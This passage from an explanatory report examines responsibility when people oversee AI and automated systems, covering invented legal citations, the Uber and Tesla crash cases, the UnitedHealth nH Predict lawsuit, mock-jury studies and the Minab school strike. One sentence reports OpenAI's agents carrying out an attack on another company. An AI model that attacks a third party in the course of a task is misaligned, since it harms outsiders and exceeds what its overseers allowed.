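A legal citation is easier to check than a face. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and quotations. A model's developers may be unable to explain why it invented a particular case, but a lawyer can look the case up and see that it does not exist. The lawyer who signs a court filing is also clearly responsible for what is in it. If clear responsibility and an easy check were enough to prevent these errors, they should be rare.

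The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to answer an airline's motion. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court questioned them, they stood by the citations and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had not admitted the mistake promptly.

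Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, has kept a public list of such cases from around the world. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) recorded two of the earlier totals, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal software, recorded the latest:

| Date | Cases on the list | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
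| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 were in the United States. The total is still growing, but the pace has been steady since December 2025. The dates show when Charlotin listed the cases, which may be some time after the courts decided them.

Nobody knows how many filings people write with AI, so the list can't show what share of them contain invented cases. The daily count almost doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the risk per filing rose only if the number of filings written with AI grew more slowly than the count. The list also includes people who represent themselves and have no licence to lose, so the total overstates how often lawyers fail to check.

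On the other hand, Charlotin generally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material, and courts must miss some of it. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, because it would also have turned up more cases from 2023 and 2024. But a judge who missed a false citation in 2023 wrote nothing about it, so there is no decision about it to find now.

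Lawyers still need to check the output of specialist legal tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering still produced false material at rates of 17% to 33%. A lawyer may trust such a system more than a general chatbot because it was built for legal work.

In these cases, thousands of people did not make an easy check that was their duty. The duty may still be useful, because lawyers who look up every citation and delete the false ones never appear on the list. A court could learn more by checking every citation in a random sample of filings, including those nobody has challenged.

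### Where the records and the experiments disagree

The hotline workers in Allegheny County seem to have coped better with wrong scores than the doctors and students did with the failing heart-sound classifier. Both groups had their own evidence, so access to evidence cannot fully explain the difference. The county told workers to treat the score as one factor among several, whereas the classifier gave a complete answer to the question participants had to decide. The hotline workers also knew their job well, and many of the wrong scores were only slightly off.

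Selective disclosure may exaggerate the contrast, because an agency whose staff had followed every wrong score would have had more reason to keep quiet. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study the fault only because the county disclosed it. They praise the county for this openness, which they say is uncommon even though such faults are common.

The bail study agrees with the pooled experiments, in which people often worsened the results of a system that was better than they were. The mammography trial is also consistent with the experiments. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, and the experiments also found that people did better with AI than without it. The trial would contradict the experiments only if it had shown that radiologists using AI did better than AI alone.

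Laboratory and field findings differ most sharply on accountability. In Skitka's laboratory, people who had to answer for their accuracy made fewer mistakes with automation. Elected judges followed advice to detain more often when voters were watching, with little effect on misconduct. The findings may differ because the experimenters knew the right answer to every case. Voters hear about defendants who commit crimes after release but rarely about those jailed unnecessarily, so a judge who wants to please them has a reason to be cautious but little reason to be accurate.

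A police department could partly close the gap by recording every match from its searches, what the officer did to check it, and how the case ended. The record would have to include the matches that officers rejected. West Fargo's police refused to seek charges against Lipps, which is the kind of override that a final human check is supposed to produce, but their decision came to light only because another department arrested her.

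## Court cases and mock juries: who is held responsible

Lipps's allegation about West Fargo became public because she sued. Lawsuits and prosecutions can reveal records that an organisation would rather keep private, and they often end with someone held responsible. Their outcomes can therefore be used to test the two predictions from the philosophical debate, that courts will find nobody at fault or that they will blame the person nearest to the harm.

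### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified Herzberg. Its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives this sequence:

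| Seconds before impact | Classification | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Placed her outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Predicted that she would stay still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Switched between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would stay still |
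| 2.5 | Bicycle | Predicted that she would move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Placed her partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Placed her fully in the car's path, but held back any braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow down |

Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it.

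The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the system raised too many false alarms, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies during that second. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

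Software of this kind usually relies on trained networks to classify objects. The NTSB accounted for the crash without explaining why a particular set of laser reflections was classified as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Any classifier will sometimes be uncertain about an object at night, and the car failed because of the rules people had written for handling that uncertainty. Uber could explain and change those rules. When it ran the same scene through revised software, the system recognised a pedestrian at about 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact. Any difficulty Uber had in explaining its classifier therefore played little part in the crash or the investigation.

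Vasquez could see the road and brake at any time. At 44 miles per hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 57 metres to stop, a distance the car covered in just under three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But a camera inside the car showed that Vasquez spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up only about a second before the impact. Her phone was streaming a television programme. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to it and was checking work messages on another device.

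The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and failing to guard against their complacency. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely used its in-car cameras to check whether operators were watching the road. The board also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing, as contributing factors.

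Under Sterz and colleagues' conditions, Uber gave Vasquez causal power but did little to protect her self-control. Dull work does not excuse choosing to stream a television programme, but the company could have foreseen inattention and guarded against it.

In March 2019, the prosecutor reviewing the case, from neighbouring Yavapai County, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, for an undisclosed sum, so no jury decided how much of the fault was the company's.

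The record supports Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that the operator was not simply a scapegoat. But the investigators who faulted her also found several failings in how Uber ran its tests, and nobody responsible for those failings was charged.

### Tesla's third of the blame

The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided the fault between the driver and Tesla. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign at a T-junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

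McGee could have seen the junction if he had looked up. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla argued that this made him solely responsible and that no car on the market could have prevented the crash. McGee accepted that he was at fault, but told the court he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had encouraged this expectation in the way it promoted Autopilot, had let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for, and had done too little to make sure they were paying attention.

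In August 2025, the federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla and 67% on McGee. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay only its share. The jury also added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant for especially bad conduct. These applied to Tesla alone, so the split in fault did not reduce them.

| | Millions of dollars |
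|---|---|
| Compensation for the plaintiffs' losses | 129.0 |
| McGee's share (67%) | 86.4 |
| Tesla's share (33%) | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | 200.0 |
| Total award against Tesla (42.6 + 200.0) | 242.6 |

The jury assigned two thirds of the fault to the driver, McGee, but more than four fifths of the award against Tesla did not depend on that division. McGee had settled with the plaintiffs separately and was not a defendant at the trial, so the jury's percentage did not determine what he paid. Each percentage point of fault assigned to him did, however, reduce what Tesla owed by $1.29 million.

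Tesla said it would appeal and that a pretrial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $170 million. The plaintiffs replied that the limit was three times the entire compensation, which would leave the award unchanged. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to appeal to the federal appeals court in Atlanta. A higher court could still reduce the award or order a new trial, so other companies cannot yet treat the verdict as settled law.

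The plaintiffs' case concerned where Tesla allowed Autopilot to operate, how the company monitored drivers and what it told them, all of which Tesla could explain. The plaintiffs did not have to explain why Autopilot's networks had failed to respond to the end of the road. In the dispute over evidence, they accused Tesla of hiding or losing data and video from the seconds before the crash, which an expert later recovered. Tesla said it had made an honest mistake.

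The verdict is also not typical. California juries had found for Tesla in two Autopilot trials in 2023, and the company settled another prominent case just before trial in 2024. The verdict shows that a jury can hold a company responsible for relying on a human supervisor who was likely to stop paying attention, but it does not show how often juries will do so.

### A promise that doctors would decide

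The plaintiffs in *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, a lawsuit over nursing-home care, allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, in place of doctors, to decide when to stop paying for their care. They were members of Medicare Advantage plans, private insurance plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for older people.

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built a tool called nH Predict. The newsletter says it estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million earlier ones.

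UnitedHealth disputes what the program is for. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates, among other things, how much a patient will improve, how long she will stay and what help she will need at home. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physical therapists and similar professionals, handle most of the work. They may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, she refers the case to one of about 122 doctors, called medical directors. UnitedHealth says that only these doctors deny coverage, and that they look at each patient's clinical information and do not rely on nH Predict.

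No court has yet decided which account is right:

| Question | What the plaintiffs or critics say | UnitedHealth's reply | Court's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the coverage? | nH Predict, in place of doctors | Only doctors, without relying on nH Predict | None yet |
| Could staff depart from the estimate? | Those who did risked discipline or dismissal | Coordinators use their own clinical judgment to schedule reviews | None yet |
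| How often was nH Predict wrong? | About 90% of the time | Denies it | None yet |
| What happened to Lokken? | He lost coverage while he still needed care | Admits that it denied coverage and that appeals followed, but denies the main allegations | None yet |

The last reply comes from UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), in which the company also says it doesn't know enough to confirm much of the complaint's account of Lokken's care.

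The allegation about discipline matters most for judging the human check. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that the complaint, citing the news site STAT, describes employees who lost their jobs for not following the model. HEALTH CARE un-covered adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected number of days. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target presumably applied to the average over many patients, so a coordinator could let one patient stay longer if others left sooner, but it would still give her a strong reason to agree with the program.

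According to UnitedHealth's own account, coordinators also use the program to help choose when to review whether a patient still needs care. An earlier review gives the insurer an earlier opportunity to refer the case to a doctor and end coverage. Even if a doctor made every denial without seeing the program's estimate, the program would still have affected which patients came up for review and when.

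### Why the case turns on a few words in a contract

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' original claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on the standards these plans must meet. For example, he would have had to apply Medicare's standards to decide whether UnitedHealth had refused care unreasonably.

Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about their care. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2025) reports that Tunheim reasoned he could compare this promise with what the company did without deciding what care Medicare required. The Star Tribune quotes him calling this a matter of "basic contract principles". He later confirmed that the remaining claims cover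 only breaches of the plan documents.

The plaintiffs therefore have to prove that a program made a decision that the contract reserved for people. They do not have to prove that nH Predict's estimate for Lokken was wrong, or explain how the program reached it. Their claim can be tested even if nobody can explain the model, because it depends on what the staff did, and staff can testify about that.

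But it isn't obvious when a doctor has *made* a decision. If a medical director read the whole file and then denied coverage, UnitedHealth kept its promise, even if she was mistaken. If she never opened the file and approved whatever end date the program suggested, the plaintiffs have a good argument that it broke that promise. Most disputes will probably fall between these two cases. HEALTH CARE un-covered mentions a separate suit against the insurer Cigna, which alleges that its doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. A doctor signs every denial in such a process, but few people would say she decided each case.

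The plaintiffs also rely on a promise that the insurer would give members every reason for a denial in writing. If they prove that the estimate was one of the reasons, leaving it out could also be a breach.

An insurer can weaken this kind of accountability by rewriting its documents. If it tells members in next year's plan that staff may use AI to help decide, a similar claim will be much harder to bring. California's SB 1120 is harder to avoid because an insurer can't remove a statutory duty by changing its documents.

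### What the insurer had to disclose

In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided which documents UnitedHealth had to hand over. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) divided them roughly as follows:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The program | How nH Predict works, its design goals and expected benefits, and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
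| The people who built it | Names of those who designed, developed, approved and introduced it | – |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's records on nH Predict, and its members' names | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Staff incentives | Evaluation, pay and discipline records for the coordinators and medical directors concerned | Discipline records for all other naviHealth staff |
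| Money | Savings that the company expected on this kind of care when it bought naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
| Individual decisions | Contact details for staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients | The same details for every patient |

UnitedHealth had argued that the developers' identities were irrelevant because nH Predict did not make coverage decisions. Elkins replied that whether it did was the question the case had to settle, and that the company could argue the point later. She also ordered documents going back to 2017, two years before UnitedHealth began using the program, so that the plaintiffs could see whether the company's practices changed. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. That is a reason to look further, but it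 doesn't show that the program caused the increase, because the company brought in a new contractor at the same time.

Elkins let UnitedHealth keep the source code, data and rules because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim. Burrell would call this secrecy. With the code, an expert could have re-entered Lokken's details with a different age or diagnosis and recorded how the estimate changed. But the order focuses on the evidence that best shows whether staff were free to disagree. A memo threatening coordinators who miss a target would help the plaintiffs more than the source code would.

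An expert could also compare the estimates with the dates coverage ended. A close match would be suspicious but not conclusive, as with loan officers who nearly always follow the score. The expert could then look for cases in which the patient's own doctor recorded a setback, such as an infection, after nH Predict made its estimate. If coverage still ended on the predicted day in most of these cases, it would be hard to believe that someone had considered each patient afresh.

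Nothing in the public record establishes whether naviHealth's developers can explain individual estimates. The contract claim would be much the same either way.

### Why 90% of appeals is not 90% of decisions

Many posts and articles about the case say nH Predict has a 90% error rate. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the number comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of their appeals but only about 0.2% appealed.

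If there were 10,000 denials, those figures would mean that 20 patients appealed and 18 won. Nobody reviewed the other 9,980 denials, so the insurer could have been wrong in anywhere from 18 cases (0.18%), if all of those denials were right, to 9,998 (99.98%), if all were wrong. The appeals alone cannot narrow this range, because the patients who appealed were not a random sample. They may have had the strongest cases, or a relative with time to fight the denial. Others may have had equally strong cases but been too ill to appeal.

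In June 2026, the inspector general of the US health department published better data in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers 19 insurers, which denied 12% of the requests they received in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of the denials that were appealed. The insurers therefore reversed about 17% of all denials, but the share that were wrong could be far higher because most were never appealed.

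The inspector general reasonably concluded that some patients had been denied care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed were concerning. A reversal does not always mean that the first decision was unreasonable, since an appeal can bring new medical records, but a system that reverses 95% of appealed denials has a serious problem with its first decisions.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests and denied 14% of them, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, from an association of care providers for older people, treats this figure as a measure of how often algorithms or AI tools get decisions wrong. There are two things wrong with that, apart from the missing appeals.

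The inspector general's figure counts denials, while a model's error rate would have to count all of its estimates, including those for patients whose care the insurer approved. Measuring that rate would require comparing each predicted length of stay with how long the patient needed. The figure also covers only requests for admission, while Lokken's complaint is about the end of a stay. UnitedHealth says that its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the period that the inspector general studied.

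But if, as UnitedHealth argues, doctors made all of these denials without relying on nH Predict, then 97% of the doctors' denials that were appealed were overturned. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* puts the figure for UnitedHealth's own plans at 99.7%. The insurer can cite its doctors' role to show that no program made the decision, but it can hardly do so to show that the final human check worked well.

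### Where the Lokken case stands

The case is still a long way from a verdict. The judge has not certified it as a class action, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In its *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may be pushed back. After a hearing on 1 September, the court issued a *Scheduling Order* (2026) that moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, and it asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable.

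At the same hearing, the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence against the way the plaintiffs calculate their losses. The plaintiffs can't ask a state-law court to decide what care Medicare owed them, so they argue, among other things, that they paid too much for their insurance. According to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they were paying for human review that they did not get. UnitedHealth's new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which can prevent customers from suing over a price that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the doctrine protects a company only if the regulator knew about the practice in question.

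If the plaintiffs win compensation only for the premiums, the remedy may not match the harm. The Star Tribune reports that the families paid up to $70,000 for continued care, while the difference in premiums between a plan with human review and one without it might be a few dollars a month. The plaintiffs are also claiming compensation for the breaches, but the court has not decided what that could include.

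### What mock jurors think of doctors and drivers

There are too few real verdicts to show how a human reviewer's behaviour affects the blame she receives, so researchers have given members of the public invented cases and changed one detail at a time.

Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, recruited 1,334 American adults. Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Some participants read that the radiologist had worked without AI. Others read that an AI system had also missed the problem, or that it had found the problem and the radiologist had disagreed. The table gives the share who thought that the radiologist had failed in her duty of care:

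| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

A radiologist who overrides a correct AI system is therefore worse off than one who never had the system. She gains much less when the system makes the same mistake she does, since the small differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

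The effect on verdicts could be larger than these percentages suggest. Suppose a court draws 12 jurors at random from people like the participants in the brain-bleed case. Before discussion, a majority would favour the patient in about 56% of juries without AI, and in about 92% if the AI had found the bleed. Discussion can change jurors' minds, but the side that starts with a majority usually has an advantage.

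Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Among those who read that it had found the problem, one group was told that half of such alarms were false. This tended to make people more lenient towards the radiologist, which makes sense because someone who receives that many false alarms has to dismiss a lot of them. A hospital that records its system's error rates would therefore help its radiologists in court as well as its patients. Without such records, a radiologist who wants to be safe from lawsuits can simply never dismiss an alarm, but if half of the alarms are false, half of the patients she calls back will be healthy.

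Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found a similar pressure in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* They asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who got AI advice on the dose of a cancer drug. The system recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor either followed the advice or rejected it. The patient was harmed in every version.

| AI recommended | Doctor followed the advice | Doctor rejected the advice |
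|---|---|---|
| Standard treatment | Gave standard treatment | Gave unusual treatment |
| Unusual treatment | Gave unusual treatment | Gave standard treatment |

Participants judged the doctor more favourably when she gave standard treatment and when she followed the AI. When the AI recommended standard treatment, they therefore judged her more favourably for following it than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended something unusual, she could follow it or give standard treatment but not both, and participants judged her about the same either way.

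Doctors therefore have little to fear from juries when they agree with the machine, which is a poor incentive for people whose job is to catch its errors. The judges who seemed to use a bail recommendation to protect themselves from blame had a similar incentive. The incentive to agree is weakest when the machine's advice is unusual and the doctor would choose standard care instead, which is probably also when patients most need her to speak up.

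Neither study asked people to divide the blame between the doctor and the developer, so neither can show that doctors take blame that belongs to someone else. *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) did compare blame for a human and a machine, in cars. Participants read about crashes that killed a pedestrian, in which either the human or the machine was driving and the other could intervene. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the human more than the machine.

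That describes Tempe fairly well, since Uber's system failed to brake and Vasquez failed to notice. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may be too easy on faulty software if they set the standards for such cars, and suggest that national regulation may be needed instead. The jury in *Benavides* partly supports their warning, because it put twice as much of the fault on the driver as on Tesla. But it also awarded punitive damages much larger than Tesla's share of the compensation. The jurors in Miami heard weeks of evidence about how the company advertised its system and monitored its drivers, which participants in an experiment learn little about from a few paragraphs describing a crash.

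In all three experiments, participants answered alone, without instructions from a judge or a chance to discuss the case. In a real malpractice trial, they would also have heard experts disagree about what a competent doctor would have done. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how one fact changes people's first reactions than of what a jury would eventually decide.

### The nearest person, the company or nobody

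The prediction about crumple zones fits better than the other one, but it needs to distinguish between kinds of law. In Tempe, prosecutors charged only the person in the driving seat. They again charged only the driver after a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in Gardena, California, in 2019 and killed two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received probation. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant was criminally at fault, which is much easier with a driver who wasn't watching the road than with a company where many people each made a small part of a bad decision.

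Civil claimants have more often pursued the organisations. Uber paid Herzberg's relatives, the Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay, and the plaintiffs in *Lokken* are suing an insurer and its subsidiaries rather than the doctors who signed the denials. Someone who has been harmed usually wants compensation, and a company can afford to pay far more than a driver. This is consistent with the idea of a crumple zone, because a driver can carry most of the fault while the company carries most of the cost, as in Miami. The company's money also cannot remove a driver's criminal record or the public blame.

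These drivers also differ from the people whom the idea of a crumple zone was meant to describe. Vasquez, McGee and Riad could all have seen the danger by looking at the road, whereas a radiologist may miss a shadow that no human could have seen. None of these cases shows a court punishing someone who could not have done better, though the mock jurors' reaction to radiologists suggests that it might happen. People who know that the machine found a tumour may find it hard to believe that the tumour was difficult to see.

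Nothing in these records supports the prediction that nobody will be found at fault, but a fair test would need a case in which everyone had taken proper care. Uber had cut its crew and neglected supervision, the jury found that Tesla had behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and the *Lokken* plaintiffs accuse UnitedHealth of breaking a promise. A patient whose tumour was missed despite everyone's care would have trouble finding a lawyer, since American injury lawyers are usually paid only if they win. Her case would probably never be filed, so it would not appear in any list of verdicts.

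## Inquiries after incidents: the Minab school strike and OpenAI's agents

An inquiry can examine harms that nobody has taken to court and question people whom no plaintiff would sue. How much the public learns depends largely on who runs the inquiry and who decides what to publish. In 2026, the US military investigated its own missile strike on a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and kept the findings to itself. OpenAI investigated an attack that its AI agents had carried out on another company, let outside researchers read the agents' records, and published an account. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code.

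### The strike on the school

Missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school on 28 February, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry and gives the fullest account of it. It reports that two American Tomahawk missiles struck the building and its grounds, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children.

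Other counts of the dead differ. According to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported 168. Military Times cites UN and Iranian officials for a figure of at least 168, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives more than 170. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it is based on identified victims, although its researchers had to work from open sources.

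### From an old record to an approved target

The school stood on land that had once been part of a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International analyzed satellite images and found that a wall went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. A 2018 image shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times. The school also had a website. The American record still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

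One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but in a system that was not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises an earlier Los Angeles Times report, adds that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The main database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

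The entry then went into the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, including satellite images and intelligence records, on one screen. According to Klare, Anthropic's Claude model was added to Palantir's platform in late 2024, and commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. They said the Minab site was a recommended target for the first day, when American forces hit more than 1,000 targets.

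People then reviewed it. The review stages usually involve intelligence analysts, image specialists, military lawyers and commanders. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, reports that confidence in the site's military classification was high at every stage. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters that carried out the attack, used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

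In recent years, specialists in reducing civilian harm had also routinely mapped a target's surroundings and looked for signs of civilians, though this check was never compulsory. Officials told Bloomberg that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team looked at the Minab site. The officials could not say whether the team would have spotted the school.

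Where the reviewers got their information mattered more than how many reviewers there were. Suppose five reviewers each have an even chance of noticing that a target is wrong. If they check independently, all five will miss the mistake only about 3% of the time. But if they all rely on the same database entry, they will all miss the mistake whenever that entry is wrong. The hotline workers in Allegheny County had separate evidence because they had heard the call. At Minab, comparing a recent satellite image with an old one, or searching the internet, would have provided separate evidence.

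### Did Maven cause the mistake?

Officials in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

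Both sides could be right. If nobody designed Maven to check its data, it did not malfunction when it left the error in place. But if staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was doing it, the program was still part of the reason the error went uncorrected. Skipping the check would be an error of omission, like those the medical students made in the prescribing experiment.

A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and that these have already caught some anomalies. This suggests that such a check was technically possible before the strike, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide one.

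Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that in March former military officials blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. He argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since a simple internet search could have revealed the school. Officials also told the New York Times that month that the error was "unlikely to have been the result of new technology" (quoted in Klare).

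Bloomberg's account deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom, because it came six months later and from people involved in the inquiry. But its sources are anonymous, and military officials may want to share the blame with a contractor. The accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Everyone agrees that people left the record out of date, and the dispute is about whether reliance on Maven made anyone less likely to notice.

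No public evidence shows that an unexplainable model output caused the strike, although Maven uses models that their developers cannot fully explain. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. If it ranked the Minab site, nobody outside the government has seen the result. A high ranking would need little explanation, and an officer with a printed list could have made the same choice, because Centcom wanted to hit the Revolutionary Guard's naval forces early and the database listed the site as one of the Guard's facilities.

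Military Times also cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. These figures are a good reason for caution when Maven is used to find a vehicle in drone footage, but they have little bearing on Minab, where the target's location and description seem to have come from an existing record.

Anthropic has since lost its military work. Klare attributes this to the company's refusal to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and says the Pentagon has recruited other developers, including OpenAI, to replace it. Refusing to build fully autonomous weapons would not have kept Claude out of the Minab strike. Maven made recommendations and people approved the target, so it was not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. A developer that objects only to full autonomy can therefore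 still supply a system whose users approve its recommendations too quickly.

### Earlier strikes in Somalia and Syria

The US military had used AI from Project Maven, the programme behind the platform, for years before the war. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars on 18 November, examines the AI's early use in Somalia, where American forces introduced it in December 2017. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased afterwards and that there is no evidence that the AI reduced it.

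The number of strikes Maven assisted remains classified, so outsiders cannot compare those strikes with the others. The increase could have other causes. For example, the Trump administration had relaxed its rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017. Shabibi's analysis therefore does not establish that Maven caused additional deaths. It is still a fair challenge to people who claim that Maven made targeting more accurate, since the military has the data to support that claim if it is true.

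He also describes an attack that directly followed a model's output. In 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven's image recognition detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm and said the three had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

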